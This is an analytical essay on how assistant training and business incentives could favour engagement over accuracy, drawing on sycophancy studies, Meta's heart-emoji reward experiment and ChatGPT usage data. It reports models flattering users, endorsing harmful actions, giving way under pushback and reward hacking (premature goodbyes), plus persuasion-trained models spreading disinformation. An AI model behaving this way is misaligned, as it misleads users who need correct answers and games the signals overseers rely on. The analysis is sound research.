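# How engagement-seeking use could crowd out truth-seeking use of AI assistants

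## The worry, and how users' reactions reach an assistant's training

General AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. People use them for facts, code and second opinions, and also for jokes, stories, comfort and companionship. A company usually serves most of these uses through one default model, the version users get unless they choose another. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default in May 2026, the new model went out to all users, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The worry is that entertainment, reassurance and companionship bring in so much usage and money that companies will shape the shared model around them, giving worse answers to people who need correct ones.

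Suppose two people give an assistant the same plan for a café and ask, "What do you think of my plan?" Ana has not yet invested and wants to know whether the numbers hold up. Ben has already signed the lease and wants some encouragement before opening day. The plan has a serious flaw, because the rent is more than the café can plausibly earn. Ana needs an answer that leads with the rent, but that answer would disappoint Ben. Praising the idea and leaving out the rent would please Ben but could cost Ana her savings. A kind tone can make the bad news easier to hear, but the assistant still has to decide whether to include it.

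The assistant could serve both if it could tell them apart, but often it can't. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about its public rules for model behavior, OpenAI concedes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation." Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer applications, drew a similar conclusion from user research. Some people want direct and neutral replies, others want empathy, and "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs," she wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. OpenAI responded by offering preset personalities, such as candid, friendly and professional. These change the style of the answers but not the model's capabilities, so they help more with tone than with deciding whether to mention the rent.

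### Kinds of use, not kinds of people

Ana's request is *truth-seeking use*, because its value to her depends on the answer being correct. This kind of use includes looking up a fact, checking a belief and weighing a decision. Ben's request is *engagement-seeking use*, which people value for the experience itself. It includes entertainment, role-play, reassurance and company.

The same person can use an assistant in both ways. Simo writes that most people "have needs for both." Ben, for example, may want a pep talk tonight and a frank assessment of the accounts tomorrow. So the worry is not that serious users will lose out to frivolous ones, and it doesn't imply that comfort or play is a bad reason to use a chatbot. Reassurance is harder to classify, because people tend to ask for it in the form of a factual question.

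*Epistemic reliability* is the extent to which an assistant's answers are accurate, suitably uncertain and unaffected by what the user wants to hear. A model can have the relevant knowledge and still tell users what they want to hear. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) varied only the standing instructions given to a single model, GPT-5.4-mini. They asked it questions from a truthfulness test, then had a simulated user push back repeatedly in favor of another answer. The model scored 81.9% when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when instructed to put agreement first. Since the underlying model was the same, the differences came from how readily it gave in to the user.

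Giving way like this is one form of *sycophancy*, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, whether by agreeing, flattering or validating. Sycophancy can be hard to spot where there is no plain fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use "social sycophancy" for answers that affirm a person's actions or self-image. They point out that such an answer can even contradict what the person said. Someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to be told they didn't.

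Finally, *crowding out* happens when a product becomes worse for one kind of use because its maker is adapting it to another. If an assistant's answers get worse because its owner switched models to cut computing costs, that isn't crowding out, since the owner wasn't adapting the assistant to a different use.

### How a company makes a chat assistant

The first stage is *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue a passage in almost any style, but it isn't yet very useful as an assistant. *Post-training* is all the training that comes after, and it shapes how the model answers.

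The clearest public account of the later steps is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. The steps for a ChatGPT update run roughly like this:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The model learns from a broad set of ideal responses, which people or existing models have written.
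2. Reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and the training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more frequent.
3. Offline evaluations. Staff run the candidate model on fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and so on. Experts also spend time talking to it, and separate tests check its safety.
4. *A/B tests*. A small share of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares what the two groups do.
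5. Launch.

OpenAI says its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its rules, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, so a developer can weaken the influence of the correctness signal by adding another signal, even if the correctness signal itself stays the same.

Many of these scores come from a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict people's ratings. Those people may be paid annotators who follow guidelines. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) stresses that they may also be end users clicking a thumbs-up. Records of what end users liked are called *user signals*, and a company can use them to train models or to select among models.

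Users' reactions therefore serve both as a training signal in reinforcement learning and as a criterion in the A/B test for choosing which version to launch. For its A/B tests, OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns." Usage patterns could include measures of engagement such as *daily active users*, the number of people who use a product on a given day, but OpenAI does not specify which patterns it means.

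The training signal is much stronger than an A/B test. It can be used to grade a vast number of individual answers, while an A/B test yields little more than a yes or no on a finished candidate. But an A/B test can favor traits that nobody set out to train. If a new version happens to flatter people and they respond well to it, it does better in the test. A/B tests can also favor changes to settings outside the model's training. In January 2026, OpenAI cut the default thinking time of one ChatGPT model after it "observed users prefer faster responses," according to its *Model Release Notes*, which describe such changes as a balance between answer quality and speed.

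### A reward built from heart emojis

Meta has published an unusually complete example. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a feature of the Meta AI chatbot that lets users attach a heart to a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with *retention*, meaning whether people come back. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that a new user was still active in the second week.

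The team then trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a heart. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The model being trained wrote four replies to each prompt, and the team used the highest-scoring one in the next update. They A/B tested three versions with real users, on at least a million prompts each. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

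| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The odd result in the last column arose because people often leave a heart as they sign off. The reward model had therefore learned to score farewells highly, and the most heavily optimized version began saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished. This is *reward hacking*, in which training reinforces an easy feature that raises the score without the quality the score was meant to track.

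Users' hearts clustered in emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing, and the largest gains in the A/B test came in role-play, relationship support and companionable chat. A signal like this comes mostly from engagement-seeking use, but training on it changes the model that everyone shares. Users also gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

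The helpfulness score predicts annotators' overall verdicts, so its fall does not by itself show that accuracy fell. Some of the drop may come from dividing a fixed amount of training among more goals, since Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. They also showed that Meta could use the heart score to block a version that users would like less before it launched. Across ten earlier model versions, the predicted scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. They advised using the score this way only alongside other checks, including one for factuality.

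User signals don't have to work against truth-seeking use. Their effect depends on whether users can tell a correct answer from a pleasant one when they react. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns its users' interactions into reward signals and can ship a retrained model about five hours later. A programmer usually finds out fairly soon whether the code runs, while Ana might not find out about the rent for a year.

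### Counting heads

There is also a mathematical reason why one reward model may fail to serve Ana and Ben together. Standard methods give each answer *a* a score *u(a)* and assume that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

exp(*u(a)*) / (exp(*u(a)*) + exp(*u(b)*)).

Training then adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. Those choices may depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as what each person wanted. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in that case, the scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

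This rule counts how many people prefer an answer, not how much they care. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who ask about their plans are like Ben, and the encouraging answer is worth one point more to each of them than the candid one. For each of the other 20, who are like Ana, the candid answer is worth ten points more. The candid answer does more good in total, by 200 points to 80. But the encouraging answer wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns to say little about grants for low-income students because most of its customers are well off.

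The result depends on Ana's aim being hidden. If she adds "be blunt, I'm about to invest," a reward model can learn to score answers to that message differently. The result also depends on which kind of use supplies most of the comparisons, since the candid answer would win with 80 Anas and 20 Bens.

### The four links

For engagement-seeking use to crowd out truth-seeking use, four things have to be true together:

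1. Engagement-seeking use grows faster than truth-seeking use, or pays more.
2. The firm's revenue, or the metric it has chosen to steer by, follows that use.
3. That metric enters the design or training of the product.
4. Answers to truth-seeking questions get worse as a result.

Nobody has to intend this outcome. Cheng and colleagues argue that if people prefer validating answers and return for more, developers have little reason to remove the validation, and training on positive feedback can amplify it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users' comments, found a widespread belief that sycophancy is a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, but Cheng and colleagues' claim is more modest and more plausible.

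Firms can break the chain, most directly at link 3, where the metric would enter training. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimizing responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site," and its rules treat truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. This is real evidence against the worry, but a stated aim doesn't guarantee the result of training. OpenAI says training can inadvertently teach behavior its rules forbid, and that it treats this as a serious bug. Research on user signals has also continued. In *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1*, a 2025 episode of the OpenAI Podcast, Christina Kim, a research lead for post-training, described work on reward models that draw on data from ChatGPT's users.

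The step from training to worse answers (link 4) isn't certain, because a model might learn to be warm with Ben and stay exact with Ana. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that the habit spreads, because when preference labels reward affirmation, models come to confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens, and how much. It's also hard to observe from outside, because assistants keep improving for other reasons. An assistant could become more accurate every year and still be less accurate than it would have been under a different reward.

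Later cases, from prediction markets to ChatGPT, therefore need to be checked one link at a time. Growth in companion chatbots, which companies sell mainly as friends, partners or characters to talk to, would support link 1 but would not be evidence for the other three. Link 2 can hold even where most people want accuracy, if the firm bases its decisions on its *marginal users*, who are so close to joining or leaving that a small change to the product can sway them.

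## Why a firm may make its product worse for some of its users

A firm that sells one version of a product has to choose one level of quality for all its customers, and it has a reason to choose a level that isn't best for them as a whole. Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopolist setting both price and quality responds to the marginal buyer, who is barely willing to buy, while the best choice for buyers overall depends on the average buyer. The firm can't learn from prices how much its more committed customers value quality, because those customers buy either way.

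Suppose 100 people subscribe to an assistant at $20 a month. Half of them would pay at most $20, and the other half would pay up to $22. Better fact-checking would be worth $1 a month to each subscriber in the first half and $10 to each in the second, or $550 in all. But the company can raise the price by only $1 before the first half leaves, so it would earn $100 more. (Keeping only the second half and charging them $32 would bring in $1,600, less than the $2,000 it earns now.) If the fact-checking costs $300 a month, the company won't build it, although it is worth more to subscribers than it costs.

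In general, let *P(x, q)* be the most that the *x*-th keenest buyer would pay for a product of quality *q*. A monopolist with *x* customers improves quality until

*x* · ∂*P(x, q)*/∂*q* = the cost of a little more quality.

The left side is the marginal buyer's valuation of an improvement multiplied by the number of customers. To maximize the total benefit to the same customers, the firm would have to use the sum of all their valuations instead, which is ∫₀ˣ ∂*P(v, q)*/∂*q* d*v*. The two are equal only when the marginal buyer values an improvement as much as the average buyer does.

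*A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2009) extended the result to businesses that serve two groups at once, such as newspapers with readers and advertisers. In one example, loyal *New York Times* readers dislike advertising more than marginal readers do but stay for the articles, so the newspaper runs more advertising than it would if it took their dislike fully into account. Weyl offers this as a theoretical possibility, without data to support it. In a published comment with the same title, Tan and Wright (2018) added that such results explain only marginal incentives, and that the total distortion in prices can be very different.

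Spence's result also leaves open which users will lose out. It implies worse answers for truth-seeking users only if they are loyal enough to put up with a decline. If they are the quickest to leave when answers get worse, the same reasoning implies that the firm will keep answers good for them.

### From marginal buyers to marginal users

Ivan Vendrov's essay *The Tyranny of the Marginal User* (2023) applies a similar idea to consumer software. A company that tries to maximize daily active users gains little from pleasing people who already open the app every day. It can increase that number only by winning or keeping people who hardly care about the product, so it redesigns the product for them.

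A blog post, *eternalizing septembers*, turns this into a small formal model and applies it to chatbots. Users differ in how much they value access to the service and how much they value each extra hour on it. The company sets a price and a design "dial," and turning the dial up makes the service more absorbing but less useful to its original users. A company that earns only subscription revenue has little reason to turn it up. If the company also earns advertising revenue for each hour of use, it can profit even when it loses several light users for each heavy user it gains. For a chatbot, the post suggests, the dial is "its degree of obsequiousness and verbosity."

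The result depends on an assumption the post describes as important: people who most value having the service tend to use it least. This may be truer of a social network's early enthusiasts than of people who use AI assistants. A programmer who runs a coding assistant all day, for example, uses it heavily and needs correct output. If most heavy users were like that, charging for usage would push the company toward accuracy, whereas in the post's model, pure usage-based pricing makes the problem as bad as it can be.

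### When a large group's tastes decide what everyone gets

Joel Waldfogel's *Preference Externalities* (1999) studies how the sizes of different groups in a local population affect what its radio stations offer. A *preference externality* is the effect that other people's tastes have on you through the products that firms find worth making. Waldfogel found large benefits within groups. Where more Black people lived, there were more stations aimed at Black listeners, and a larger share of Black residents listened to radio. A larger white population increased neither, and may have reduced both.

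*Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) later estimated how strongly radio markets favor the majority. The stations on offer were those a planner would choose if they gave white listeners' welfare two to three times as much weight as Black listeners'. In Waldfogel's account, as Knowledge at Wharton summarizes it, this happens even if nobody dislikes the smaller group, as long as making a product has substantial fixed costs and the groups want different things.

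Both conditions hold for assistants, though the first holds less firmly than it may seem. Pre-training a leading model is very expensive, but a company can give one pre-trained model several kinds of post-training for much less. Technology can also make small groups easier to serve. Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), a review of Waldfogel's later book on the subject, was less pessimistic about markets than the book and pointed to satellite radio, which reaches places too thinly populated to support many local stations. People who use an assistant for company also help pay for the pre-training that everyone shares, so their presence could make answers better or worse for truth-seeking users.

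### A worked example

Imagine an assistant with 40 million truth-seeking users, each worth $10 a month to the company, and 60 million engagement-seeking users, each worth $2. (Real people mix the two, but separate groups keep the sums simple.) The company tests a more validating model. It loses 1% of the truth-seeking users and gains 10% more engagement-seeking ones:

- 0.4 million truth-seeking users leave, which costs $4 million a month.
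- 6 million engagement-seeking users join, which brings in $12 million a month.

Revenue rises by $8 million a month, so the firm releases the model. The 39.6 million truth-seeking users who stay now get worse answers, but the firm's calculation leaves out their loss. If that loss is equivalent to $1 a month for each of them, it totals $39.6 million a month, nearly five times the extra revenue. The 60 million existing engagement-seeking users may gain as much or more, so the change could be good on balance and still crowd out truth-seeking use.

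Now suppose that each truth-seeking user is worth $50. The company loses $20 million, gains $12 million and keeps the old model.

| | Truth-seeking user worth $10 | Truth-seeking user worth $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in monthly revenue | +$8m | −$8m |
| Change in number of users | +5.6m | +5.6m |
| Share of truth-seeking users who must leave before revenue falls | 3% | 0.6% |
| Share who must leave before user numbers fall | 15% | 15% |

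If the company judges the test by user numbers, it ships the validating model in both cases. Making truth-seeking users five times as valuable reverses the decision only if the company judges the test by revenue. A company could therefore earn most of its income from people who need correct answers and still make its assistant worse for them, because the team running the A/B test was trying to raise daily active users.

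A test lasting a few weeks would also measure most of the gains but few of the losses, because people who want encouragement react to a validating answer at once, while Ana won't discover the problem with the café's rent until much later.

The example assumes that a more validating model attracts people, and the evidence for that is mixed. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated themselves 13% more likely to return to a sycophantic model for similar questions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was weakly significant.

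The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one made to avoid sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. People may like some validation and tire of more, in which case companies have a reason to stop at roughly the level users prefer. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that 54 other models from eight companies all favored the user's leaning, but that this bias showed no significant upward trend among models released since 2024. That is evidence against models becoming steadily more flattering, but it doesn't show that the level users prefer is the one that serves Ana best.

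### Conflict within one person

So far, the people who lose and the people who gain have been different. A company can also make its product worse for someone by giving that person more of what they respond to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a well-meaning party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of chips, assumes the guest wants more, and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

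Their model describes someone scrolling through a feed. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the item in front of it, and a reflective side, which looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the person could get from spending that time elsewhere.
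- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item makes the impulsive side go straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness."

A visit has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each item brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. After that the person would like to leave, but the impulsive side carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of those wastes *W*. So

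expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away. The figures below take *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Lasting interest (*q*) | Moreishness (*p*) | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |
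| 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but in one the person gains nothing from the visit and in the other they gain a great deal. A company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps raising moreishness, engagement will climb until the person abruptly quits, and in this simple case engagement peaks when the benefit has fallen to zero. The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, so this can go wrong even without greed.

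The model of a feed carries over fairly naturally to an assistant if each item is another exchange of messages. Ben, who has signed the lease, may keep asking for reassurance tonight and wish tomorrow that he had spent the time on the accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement can mislead even when users have no impulsive side, if content takes longer to deliver what they came for. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Similarly, an assistant would look more engaging if it took five messages to give an answer it could have given in one.

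The model assumes, rather than shows, that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. It doesn't imply that everything people enjoy is bad for them, because engagement is a good guide to benefit when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could test whether this is true of its product by asking people whether they are glad they spent the time, or by suggesting breaks and seeing who leaves. It could also check whether longer sessions come with fewer visitors. Counting users helps because dissatisfied people eventually stay away, but in the worked example the count hid the harm because new arrivals outnumbered the people who left.

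### What would stop crowding out

The simplest solution would be an answer that suits both uses. Naveed and Fain point out that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism. Many requests probably allow for such an answer, but Ben's doesn't.

Separate models or settings would let the company stop compromising between engagement-seeking and truth-seeking users. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) gives the standard economic model, in which a seller offers several qualities at different prices and buyers choose among them. But the seller has a reason to hold down the quality of the cheaper versions, so that people who would pay more don't settle for them. Truth-seeking users on a free plan could then get worse answers because of pricing rather than crowding out. Veiga, Weyl and White note in *Multidimensional Platform Design* (2017) that many platforms can't make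 separate offers to separate groups, and so design the shared product to attract the most valuable users. An AI company can separate its users more easily because it can offer several models and styles. But users have to pick the right one. Someone who wants to hear that a plan is sound is unlikely to switch on a blunt setting first, and most of the benefit is lost if people stay on the default.

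When switching is easy, more truth-seeking users leave. In the worked example, with each worth $10, the validating model no longer pays once 3% of them go. A rival could then build a business on the people the first company neglected, although *eternalizing septembers* predicts that the rival will face the same temptation once it has grown. People who want more validation can switch just as easily. Competition for approval can reward dishonesty when the audience can't check what it hears. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Those models were writing pitches and posts, not answering users' questions, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they show why more competitors wouldn't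 automatically mean more candor.

Reputation protects quality better where users notice mistakes. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a market in which long-lived sellers of AI services deal repeatedly with the same users, and the users with the most at stake mind fabricated answers the most. Competition lowers prices only to the minimum at which sellers still find it worthwhile to make an effort. This account is plausible for coding tools but less so for personal advice, because users are glad to receive flattering errors and may never trace them back to the assistant.

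Truth-seeking users who pay more can also protect themselves. In the example, the company loses money with the validating model once each truth-seeking user is worth more than $30 a month. This is more than hypothetical, since OpenAI turned to coding and business customers in 2026. But the protection works only if the company bases its decisions on revenue, and it covers only what those customers check. A business that pays for working code, for example, gives the company little reason to be frank with Ana about her rent.

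Personalization can make the problem worse, even though it looks like the most complete solution because it could give Ana and Ben different assistants without either having to choose one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models with and without information about the user. Placing a matching one-paragraph profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile that didn't match made little difference, which suggests that the models were adapting to the particular person. The effect weakened when 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) separated the profile from the question.

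*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that stored profiles of users often increased agreement, though not in every model. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was bad at building profiles, and information about the user didn't make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic either. The study attributes much of the problem to mirroring, in which a model personalizes an answer by reflecting the user's views back.

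Whether personalization helps depends on what the assistant adapts to. If it works out that Ana is about to invest and needs the numbers checked, personalization removes the conflict. If it learns only that Ana is excited about cafés and likes encouraging replies, it will treat her like Ben. It also can't resolve the conflict between what Ben wants tonight and what he will want tomorrow by averaging the two. Mirroring could also remove the company's only warning in the worked example, the 1% of truth-seeking users who left. Each person would get an assistant that seemed to agree with them, so fewer would leave, and revenue and user numbers would both look better.

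## What people use assistants for, and which answers they reward

The worked example assumed 60 million engagement-seeking users and 40 million truth-seeking ones, a split that would make the first step in the argument easy to establish. The best evidence, OpenAI's records of how adults use ChatGPT, suggests that a much smaller share of users come for company and play. But people who come for advice also tend to reward answers that validate them, so the conflict may arise even without a separate group of engagement-seeking users.

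### What people type into ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. To protect privacy, no person read them. A language model labeled what the user wanted in each message, using the earlier messages in the conversation as context. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play made up 0.4%. Writing and seeking information made up 24% each.

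OpenAI has since turned this work into a regular data release called Signals, using the same classifier instructions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026, and the latest version, 3.0, samples a million messages a month. The topic shares below come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), except for the last row, which is 100% minus the sum of the others.

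| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Seeking information, self-expression and other | 24.3% | 37.1% |

Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that seeking information makes up about a fifth of messages, roughly the same share as writing. Self-expression and "other" together make up about 16%, so self-expression alone accounts for no more than that. OpenAI defines self-expression as greetings and chitchat, relationships and personal reflection, and games and role-play, while "other" includes questions about the model itself and messages that the classifier couldn't interpret. Self-expression seems to be growing, since Rijo finds that people use ChatGPT more for chatting than they did two years ago, but it is well behind practical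 guidance, which has been the largest topic every month since March 2025.

The share of work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the same period. Most personal questions aren't entertainment, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean a turn toward entertainment. OpenAI's instructions to the classifier give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message unrelated to work, and the person asking presumably wants the right answer. Their example of a work-related message, "rewrite this HR complaint," depends less on facts.

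Signals leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI thinks coding agents are probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of Americans' work use of ChatGPT in a year. The clearest growth in anything like play is in images and other media, which more than quadrupled, though that topic includes analyzing pictures as well as making them.

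OpenAI recalculated the earlier months for the new version, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly, and small differences between them don't mean much. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out that the 2025 study had non-work use above 70% by June 2025, while the new series has it at 67.8% in September 2026.

A more serious problem is that the classifier sorts messages by topic, which is a poor guide to motive. It also labels each message as asking, doing or expressing. "Asking" covers requests for facts or guidance that would help the user know more or choose better, and it made up 49% of messages in the 2025 study. But Ana and Ben typed the same words about the café, so both messages would count as asking, even though Ben wanted encouragement. The classifier can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who asks how to end a quarrel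 with a sister may need sound advice, but the classifier could file the message under relationships and personal reflection. The 2.3% for that topic and role-play is therefore a poor measure of how many people hope to hear something nice, though it is a decent measure of how many messages are openly about personal life or play.

### From messages to people, money and training data

Even 2.3% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages is about 58 million messages a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in 2025 that the proportion of people using ChatGPT for "parasocial relationships" was "very small," according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. Altman was talking about people, while Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, and neither measured the share of time on ChatGPT that goes to such use.

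Surveys make personal use look much more common than OpenAI's figures do, mostly because surveys count people rather than messages. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations," and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. If 100 users each send 200 messages a month, and half of them use two of those messages to ask for relationship advice, then 50% of users ask for it but only 0.5% of messages are about it. OpenAI's figures also leave out anyone under 18, so they don't cover the surveyed teenagers.

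Surveys that ask about a wider range of uses give results closer to OpenAI's data. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of over 5,000 American adults, employed people's most common reasons for using chatbots were searching for information (42%) and tasks at work (38%), according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*.

Averages can also hide a small group with very different habits. For OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions and found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority. The team then looked at heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, meaning the 1,000 people who sent it the most messages on any given day. Even among these users, only a small group had emotionally expressive conversations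 much of the time, and they were more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend."

Message shares are also a poor guide to revenue, because a subscriber pays the same for a month of role-play as for a month of tax questions. Advertising could change that. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) argues that personal use is good for OpenAI's advertising business, but "personal" here means unrelated to work, so it includes practical questions such as how to treat pimples.

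A use's influence on training depends on its share of users' reactions. Meta's users gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand, and those hearts clustered in emotional and personal conversations. Suppose that company and play make up 2.3% of an assistant's messages, and that people react to those replies ten times as often as to others. Those messages would then supply about 19% of all reactions. The factor of ten is invented, but the example shows how a small use could have a large influence on what a reward model learns.

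Some evidence from ChatGPT points against such a lopsided result. Search Engine Journal reports that in the 2025 study, "asking" messages scored higher for quality than the other two kinds, both with an automated classifier and in users' own feedback. So people seem to reward answers to their questions, though the ratings don't show whether they reward those answers for being correct.

So people don't appear to use ChatGPT for companionship in the huge numbers that the simplest version of the worry requires. Very many people do use it for advice, and the next question is which answers they reward.

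### What advice-seekers get

Cheng and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Science* in March 2026, measured how often assistants take the user's side. They tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, each with a reply from a columnist or a Reddit user for comparison.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts where the community had decided that they were.
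- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

The measure was the *action endorsement rate*. Of the replies that explicitly affirm what the user did or explicitly don't, it is the share that affirm it. GPT-4o classified the replies to the advice requests and the harmful actions. For the Reddit posts, the models had to give a verdict.

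Overall, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was 0%, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On the advice requests, people affirmed the user 39% of the time. If the gap is in percentage points, the models' rate was 48 points higher, or about 87%. The models also sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

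One Reddit user asked whether it was okay that they had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins, according to The Decoder.

I would not read the 49% as the distance between a typical chatbot and a typical friend.

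The 0% on the Reddit posts follows from how the team chose them. The baseline replies came from advice columnists and popular Reddit commenters, who may be blunter than most people. The rate also excludes replies that took no explicit side, and a typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they counted the unclear replies in other ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the figures describe models that companies have since replaced.

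### What advice-seekers reward

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and registered their analysis plans in advance. In each experiment, some participants got sycophantic replies about a conflict between people and others got non-sycophantic ones. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterward, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. The last two columns compare the sycophantic group's average ratings with the other group's.

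| What the experiment also varied | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Nothing else (live chat about a real conflict) | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but they didn't disappear. Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source significantly changed the effects. This is evidence against the idea that a drier preset personality would fix the problem, since a machine-like reply that took the user's side changed people's judgment about as much as a warm one.

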